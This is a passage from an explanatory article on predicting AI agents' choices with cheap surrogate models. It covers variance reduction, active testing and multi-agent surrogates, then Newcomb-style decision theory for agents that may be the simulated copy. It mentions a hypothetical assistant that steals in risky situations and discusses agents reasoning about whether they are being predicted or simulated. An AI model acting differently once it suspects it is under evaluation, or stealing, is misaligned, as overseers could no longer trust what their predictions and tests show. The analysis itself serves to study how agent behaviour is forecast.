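In practice, the company also has to estimate the surrogate's overall rate. *Sim2Val* (2025) covers this case. With n full runs and k extra runs of the surrogate alone, the factor becomes 1 − ρ²k/(n + k). In the example, ρ is 0.71, so the factor is 0.52 and the standard error falls to 3.3 points. The combination costs $343, while reaching the same precision with full runs alone would take 193 runs and cost about $470. If building the surrogate cost thousands of dollars, more full runs would be a better use of the money.

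The agent's randomness limits the correlation. If the agent accepts every offer with probability 0.7, whatever the conversation, a run of an exact copy is uncorrelated with a run of the agent. Suppose instead that it accepts half of the offers 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A single run of a surrogate with exactly these probabilities has a correlation of 0.81 with the agent's choice and removes 66% of the variance. Using the surrogate's probability for each conversation instead of a single yes or no raises the correlation to 0.9 and removes 81% of the variance.

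Prediction-powered inference is a broader method that combines a few true outcomes with many machine predictions to estimate averages and other quantities. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) connects it to an older practice in medical trials, where researchers used measurements such as blood levels of a heart enzyme to stand in for damage to the heart muscle.

The standard version sets λ to 1. In the example, this would give 74% with a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is better than ignoring the surrogate, but with a poor surrogate it would be worse. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the two models' results vary by similar amounts, a λ of 1 helps only if the correlation is above 0.5, while a λ of 0.5 helps whenever it is above 0.25. Ji, Lei and Zrnic avoid the problem by using the true outcomes to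 recalibrate the predictions, which can correct a surrogate that is, for example, too pessimistic about lamps but not about bicycles. With enough data, their estimate is never less precise than one from the true outcomes alone.

### Choosing which cases to run in full

The company picked its 100 conversations at random. Active testing instead uses a surrogate model to choose the most informative cases, then weights the results so that this selection doesn't bias the estimate.

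Using a surrogate to choose which situations to simulate in full helps most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a surrogate marks 5% of situations as risky, and an AI assistant steals in 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest, or about 1.1% overall. In 200 full runs on random situations, it would steal about twice on average, and the estimated theft rate would have a standard error of 0.74 percentage points. With 100 runs in each group, and the results weighted by the groups' sizes, the standard error would be 0.36 points. Matching that with randomly chosen situations would take about 830 runs.

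Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, showed that the surrogate can be much smaller than the target. They wanted to estimate a model's average error on tasks such as classifying film reviews, where correct labels were expensive to obtain. They used a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, with a few labelled examples in its prompt and no further training, to choose useful test cases for the 70-billion-weight version. Across four tasks, several targets and both sizes of surrogate, the median reduction in the estimate's squared error was 32% compared with choosing test cases at random. A 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model also worked as a surrogate.

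One of their experiments is closer to a predictor's problem. The labels were already available, and the aim was to run the large model on as few cases as possible. Using the surrogate to choose those cases worked better than choosing them at random on three of the four tasks, and about as well on the other.

The method was less reliable on MMLU, a harder set of exam questions, where the weaker surrogates lost much of their advantage. It also failed when the 70-billion-weight model guided its own evaluation on film reviews, because of mislabeled data. The labels were wrong for 75% of the 45 reviews on which the model scored worst, and removing the reviews with very poor scores fixed the problem. A predictor could have similar trouble if its logs recorded a failed tool call as a refusal.

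Berrada and colleagues used the surrogate only to choose cases, and found that also putting its predictions directly into the estimate usually made the results worse. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined active testing with a control variate, choosing cases where the surrogate's prediction was likely to be furthest off. Their method outperformed existing ones on tabular data and images, but they did not test it on agents.

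### Replacing the agents in a population

If each of the 69 agents in Anthropic's office market cost $2.43 to run, simulating the whole market would cost about $168. Simulating one agent with a full copy and the other 68 with surrogates at 5 cents each would cost $5.83.

In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a more extreme version in which a surrogate replaced every agent. The 17 agents had different positions on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of where the others were and chose to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The surrogate replaced these calls with a formula that turned measurements of the others' positions into probabilities for the three actions.

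The researchers built a separate surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions, because the description affected the model's choices. Changing how a position was described shifted the model's action probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.34, compared with 0.09 between repeated measurements.

All three surrogates did well on artificial situations held out of training. But a surrogate in a population also creates the situations it will face next, so Ezaki and colleagues checked whether the training data covered the situations that real populations reached. The researchers stopped work on two surrogates that failed this check. For one, the model had often moved in the training examples most similar to situations where it stayed in the population. For the other, the model had responded inconsistently to situations with the same measurements.

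When the researchers replayed situations from real populations, the third surrogate gave staying a probability of about 4% to 24% in situations where the model had always moved. It correctly predicted that the model stays when the others form two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, but it apparently extended this pattern to too many other situations. The researchers revised it to treat almost perfectly balanced situations separately.

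They then compared both versions with 44 new runs of real agents. On scales from 0 to 1, the revision reduced the average error by 0.057 for how often agents moved, 0.061 for how often they stayed, and 0.013 for how closely they ended up aligned. It did not improve every outcome in every condition. These outcomes describe the whole group, so the experiment does not show whether a full copy surrounded by surrogates would act as it does among real agents.

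The new runs took 55,600 model calls, enough to simulate 33 populations of the original size. A surrogate that needs this much testing saves money only if you plan to simulate many more than 33 such populations.

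## How does the predictor's quality change what the agent should do?

Bobble's assistant had a reason to be honest because Alice might simulate it before she decided. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor finishes before the agent chooses, so it is less obvious why the predictor's accuracy should matter to the agent. Suppose an AI agent faces the two boxes, which the predictor filled after running either an exact copy of the agent or a surrogate. The agent knows the predictor's accuracy but not its prediction.

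### How accurate must the forecast be?

Let R be the chance that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes. If the agent takes only the opaque box, it can expect R × $1,000,000. If it takes both, it can expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Neal shows that taking only the opaque box has the higher expected payoff when R is above 50.05%. This threshold is barely better than a coin toss because $1,000,000 is so much more than $1,000. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would be 55%.

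In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the other player forecasts the agent's move, makes the same move it forecasts, and is right with probability R. The agent's expected payoff is 3R if it cooperates and R + 5(1 − R), or 5 − 4R, if it defects. Cooperating is therefore better when R is above 5/7, or about 71%.

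| Accuracy | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 | 2.85 | 1.2 |

A surrogate that is right 60% of the time would therefore be good enough for the boxes but not for this prisoner's dilemma. Both thresholds come from the same formula,

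(T − S) / (T − S + C − D),

where C is the payoff when both players cooperate, D when both defect, T when only the agent defects and S when only the agent cooperates. For the boxes, taking one counts as cooperating. Neal describes a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, each of whom can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Its payoffs are the same as those of the boxes, so its threshold is also 50.05%.

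These thresholds assume that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. A surrogate that always forecasts "one box" may be right 90% of the time, but the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Let c be the chance that the predictor forecasts cooperation when the agent cooperates, and f the chance that it forecasts cooperation when the agent defects, counting one-boxing as cooperation and two-boxing as defection. Cooperation has the higher expected value in Newcomb's problem if c − f > 0.001, and in the prisoner's dilemma if 3c > 1 + 4f.

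The agent also can't compare these thresholds with the hit rates for next actions, because a random guess is right half the time on a two-way choice but almost never on a tool call with several arguments. A surrogate that matches 40% of an agent's tool calls may therefore be a good model of it, while a surrogate that predicts 60% of its two-way choices may be a poor one. The small trained model that matched 64% to 75% of an agent's actions could have an accuracy well above or below the 71% threshold in a prisoner's dilemma.

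### What three decision theories recommend

The calculation so far follows evidential decision theory, which values each option by the payoff the agent can expect given that it chooses that option. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The agent can't change what is already in the box, so this theory recommends taking both boxes whether the predictor is right 51% or 99.99% of the time. It also recommends defecting against a player that has already made its forecast.

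In a well-known argument for causal theory, Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they would want you to take both boxes. Defenders of evidential theory answer that people who take both boxes usually end up with less money than people who take only the opaque one.

Neal tests that question with a crude predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone. The participants learn that either 80% or 20% of them take one box, but not which. The predictor fills every opaque box if most people take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. A participant who takes one box has evidence that most others do too, and can be 80% confident of getting the $1 million. But in either case, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

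If a predictor uses a table of past behaviour and makes one forecast for every agent in a row, an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than agents in the same row that take one. An exact copy that shares the agent's random draws and arithmetic makes a separate forecast for each agent, so this comparison isn't possible. A better predictor therefore makes it harder for an agent that takes both boxes to dismiss the question "why aren't you rich?"

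Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may run in several places. The agent considers what would happen if this procedure gave a different output. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, a different output would also change the forecast, so the agent should take one box.

The theory is less clear for surrogates. A compressed copy runs a slightly different procedure, so the agent has to ask whether the copy would have answered differently if the original had. But the original's procedure gives only one answer, so supposing that it gave another is supposing something mathematically false. The philosopher Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and that they call this the main open question for their theory.

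Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is at least possible. This would make the case of a distilled student easier to analyze, because such an agent would probably have given different answers during training, so its student would make different forecasts.

| Predictor | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
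| Exact copy | Both boxes, unless the agent may be the copy | One box if accuracy is above 50.05% | One box |
| Compressed copy | Both boxes, unless the agent may be the copy | One box if accuracy is above 50.05% | Probably one box |
| Distilled student | Both boxes | One box if accuracy is above 50.05% | One box if the student's training answers came from the same procedure in similar choices |
| Table of past behaviour | Both boxes | One box if accuracy is above 50.05% and the agent doesn't know what the table shows | One box if the same procedure made the recorded choices |

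The condition in the last row matters because an agent can easily work out how a simple predictor makes its predictions. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If the contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. If she doesn't know what other philosophy graduate students do but thinks she is very different from them, she has no reason to think that the 99% accuracy rate applies to her.

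### Forecasting a policy instead of a random draw

An agent that chooses partly at random has a policy, meaning its probability of making each choice, and draws its choice from that policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues consider a predictor that knows the policy more realistic for AI than one that knows the result of the draw.

In their version of the boxes, the agent takes one box with probability p. The opaque box holds 10 with the same probability, and the other box holds 5. For any p, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the agent's average payoff is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take one box. Aaronson made a similar point about deciding by coin toss. If the predictor fills the box with probability p, the average payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

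The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player runs an exact copy once and does what the copy did. If the agent cooperates with probability 0.7, the copy's forecast is right 58% of the time. The copy cooperates 70% of the time whatever the agent's own draw, so the forecast is connected only to the agent's policy, and the draw is no evidence about it. An agent that cooperates with probability p gets an average payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which rises with p and reaches 3 when the agent always cooperates.

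An agent that learns from rewards may never find this policy. Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it takes must be the best available, given that policy. If it keeps trying both options, the only such policy in their version of the boxes is to take both, which earns 5 instead of 10. A learner that stops experimenting could settle on taking one box, and in some other problems a learner never settles. Developers usually train language models with other methods, which the proof may not cover.

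Bell and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars already face this kind of problem. Human drivers learn that the cars are careful, so they cut them off. If an experiment switched a car at random between careful and aggressive days, other drivers would treat it the same on both. Careful driving would then look better than it is when other drivers know the car is always careful.

### Could the agent be the copy?

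Aaronson suggests that the one deliberating might be the copy, which gives an agent who follows causal decision theory a reason to take only one box. If the agent is the copy, its choice determines what the predictor puts in the real box, without influencing the past. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson describes the person and the simulation as "tethered together", with common interests. Neal had made the same causal point earlier in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

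Neal's newer paper works out the numbers for an agent that is equally likely to be the original or the copy. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the original, for an average gain of $499,500. If w is the chance that the agent is the copy, taking one box is better whenever

1,000,000w > 1,000(1 − w),

or when w is above about 0.1%. The prisoner's dilemma again sets a higher bar. Suppose the agent expects its counterpart (the original if it is the copy, and the copy if it is the original) to cooperate. Cooperating then gains 3 if it is the copy and loses 2 if it is the original, so w must be above 40%.

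The argument works only if the copy cares what the original receives. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if the copy didn't care, since it has nearly the same thoughts as the original and never knows that it is a copy. Designers can arrange this more easily for AI agents. Kovarik and colleagues note that a designer who cares only about the real world would naturally instruct an agent to care only about the real world too, even inside a simulation.

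The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two agents that watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma and then play it for real. If the simulated players had no simulation to watch, the real ones would know that they are real, and defecting would be the only equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues solve this by showing the simulated players a simulation too, and so on, with a chance of, say, 1% at each level that no further simulation is run. There are then 99 simulated games for each real one on average. Each player is probably in a simulation, where defecting gains nothing and would make the players watching it defect. Both players can therefore cooperate in equilibrium, and this result doesn't depend on how one resolves Newcomb's problem.

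Replacing the copy with a surrogate gives the agent more clues about which one it is. A compressed copy reasons in nearly the same words as the original, and an agent can't ordinarily observe how many bits store its weights, so the argument loses little force. But if the agent has just written 300 tokens of reasoning about the boxes, it can't be a student model that answers immediately or a row in a table. Neal similarly concludes that if a simulation of you would not be conscious, and you know that you are, you should treat its forecast like one based on categories.

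Aaronson's definition of a copy as anything that predicts you reliably doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the agent's uncertainty requires something with the same thoughts. In reply to a commenter, though, Aaronson said the thoughts need to match only at the moment of choice. A surrogate that reproduced only the agent's reasoning about the boxes might then be enough.

Because the threshold for the boxes is so low, the agent doesn't need to know which method the predictor used. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the predictor used a table and a 1% chance that it ran one exact copy. The chance that the agent is that copy is then about 0.5%, so causal theory still recommends taking one box. With the same beliefs, the agent should defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

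The recommendation changes slightly if the predictor runs several copies. If it runs three and follows the majority, each copy's choice matters only when the other two disagree. Neal calculates that the agent then does best by taking one box with about 99.98% probability, which raises its average payoff to eight cents above $1,000,000.

### When the agent can run the predictor

A surrogate that is cheap for the predictor to run may also be cheap for the agent. Suppose the predictor used a student that costs 5 cents to run, and the agent can obtain the same student, prompt and seed. The agent can then run the student and learn the forecast. Once it knows the forecast, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both.

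A predictor that expects this reasoning leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Without the computing power to check the forecast, the agent might have taken one box and received $1,000,000. Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

Gary Drescher posed a problem for updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have been best before the agent observed anything. In his problem, the predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much it can compute, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent can work out the forecast by calculation alone, so the theory's advice to set observations aside doesn't help.

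The agent will find it much harder to work out what an exact copy will predict. To run the predictor, the agent would have to run a copy of itself, which would in turn run the predictor, and so on without end.

Vladimir Slepnev formalized the problem by giving the agent more computing power and the predictor stronger axioms. The agent can therefore run the predictor, while the predictor can prove what the agent will do without running it. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's into a cleaner version that uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary program can settle.

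- If the predictor has the more powerful oracle and the agent has the stronger axioms, the agent can't calculate the forecast but can prove that it will be correct. It therefore proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box.
- If they exchange strengths, the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent then takes both.

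Better prediction can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows that the other player is a powerful predictor can safely write 9, because the predictor will foresee this and write 1. Similarly, a seller's agent could exploit a buyer that predicts it well by committing to a high price.

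Slepnev also studied a predictor that runs the agent's program for a fixed number of steps and leaves the box empty if the agent hasn't decided by then. The agent has to prove within that limit that taking one box earns more, which it can do if the limit is very large and has a short description. If the limit is a long random number, every relevant proof has to include that number, and searching through all proofs of that length takes more steps than the limit allows. An agent that expects its predictor to limit the computation in each run therefore has a reason to decide early.

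### Choosing a policy before seeing the forecast

Robin Hanson, commenting on Aaronson's post, described Newcomb's problem as a case of time inconsistency. Just before the predictor collects its last data, the agent does best to be one that will take one box, but once it is choosing, it does better by taking both. This suggests the agent should settle its policy early and keep to it.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this into a procedure, using the algorithm from *Logical Induction* that gives probabilities to mathematical statements. The agent runs the algorithm briefly, chooses a policy based on the results, then runs the algorithm for longer and applies the policy to what it learns. When it chooses the policy, it doesn't yet know the forecast, but it can tell that the forecast will depend on the policy. If the predictor fills the box only for agents that are at least 95%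 likely to take one box, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95%. If the amount in the box rises with that probability, the best policy is always to take one box.

The author calls this method a "dirty trick" because it depends on choosing at the right time. The agent's beliefs are unreliable if it chooses too early, and it already knows the forecast if it chooses too late. The method offers no principled way to find that time, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also seems to fail in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent is crossing it as an experiment. The agent eventually convinces itself that it should never cross.

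A developer could more simply fix the agent's policy in its instructions before anyone builds a surrogate. The agent would then have to take only one box even after seeing whether it was empty or full, which may be hard to guarantee in a system that reasons about its instructions.

Using information that the agent doesn't have can also protect a predictor. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) analyses a predictor that has all of the player's data and possibly more, and proves that whether taking one box is best depends on the extra data. A student trained on private records of the agent's past choices would be harder for the agent to reproduce than one that anyone can download.

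### When the agent knows about the forecast

A surrogate may be least accurate when the agent knows that someone is predicting it. In ordinary bicycle sales, the seller's agent has no reason to think about forecasts. If it learns that the buyer has already predicted its answer, it may consider how the buyer did so, whether it is itself a copy, or what a reputation for firmness is worth. A surrogate trained on ordinary sales has no examples of this reasoning to learn from.

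A surrogate's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in the decisions where the agent knows about a forecast. Suppose these make up 2% of the agent's decisions, and the surrogate is right 50% of the time in them and 95% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, far above both thresholds. But evidential theory recommends taking both boxes when the agent knows about the forecast, because the surrogate is no better than chance in those decisions.

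Neal describes how this could happen to a person. While deliberating, you might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual, and doubt that a predictor who knows only your category could have foreseen it. An exact copy with the same context and random draws would produce the same argument, and a compressed copy often might, but a table never would.

To avoid this weakness, a predictor has to test its surrogate on agents that know about the forecast. What the predictor tells them about the forecast's accuracy can also change the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that follows evidential theory cooperates if it believes the forecast is 80% accurate, but defects if it believes the accuracy is 60%.

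For the version with a single forecast for everyone, Neal suggests finding a consistent figure by trial and error. The predictor tells a sample of participants that the share who take one box is either R or 1 − R, counts how many of them do, and tries other values of R until the result matches what it told them. This requires deceiving the early participants, who have to believe a figure that isn't yet true. A company could run the same procedure on copies of its own agent, but it would have to repeat it whenever the agent's model or instructions changed.
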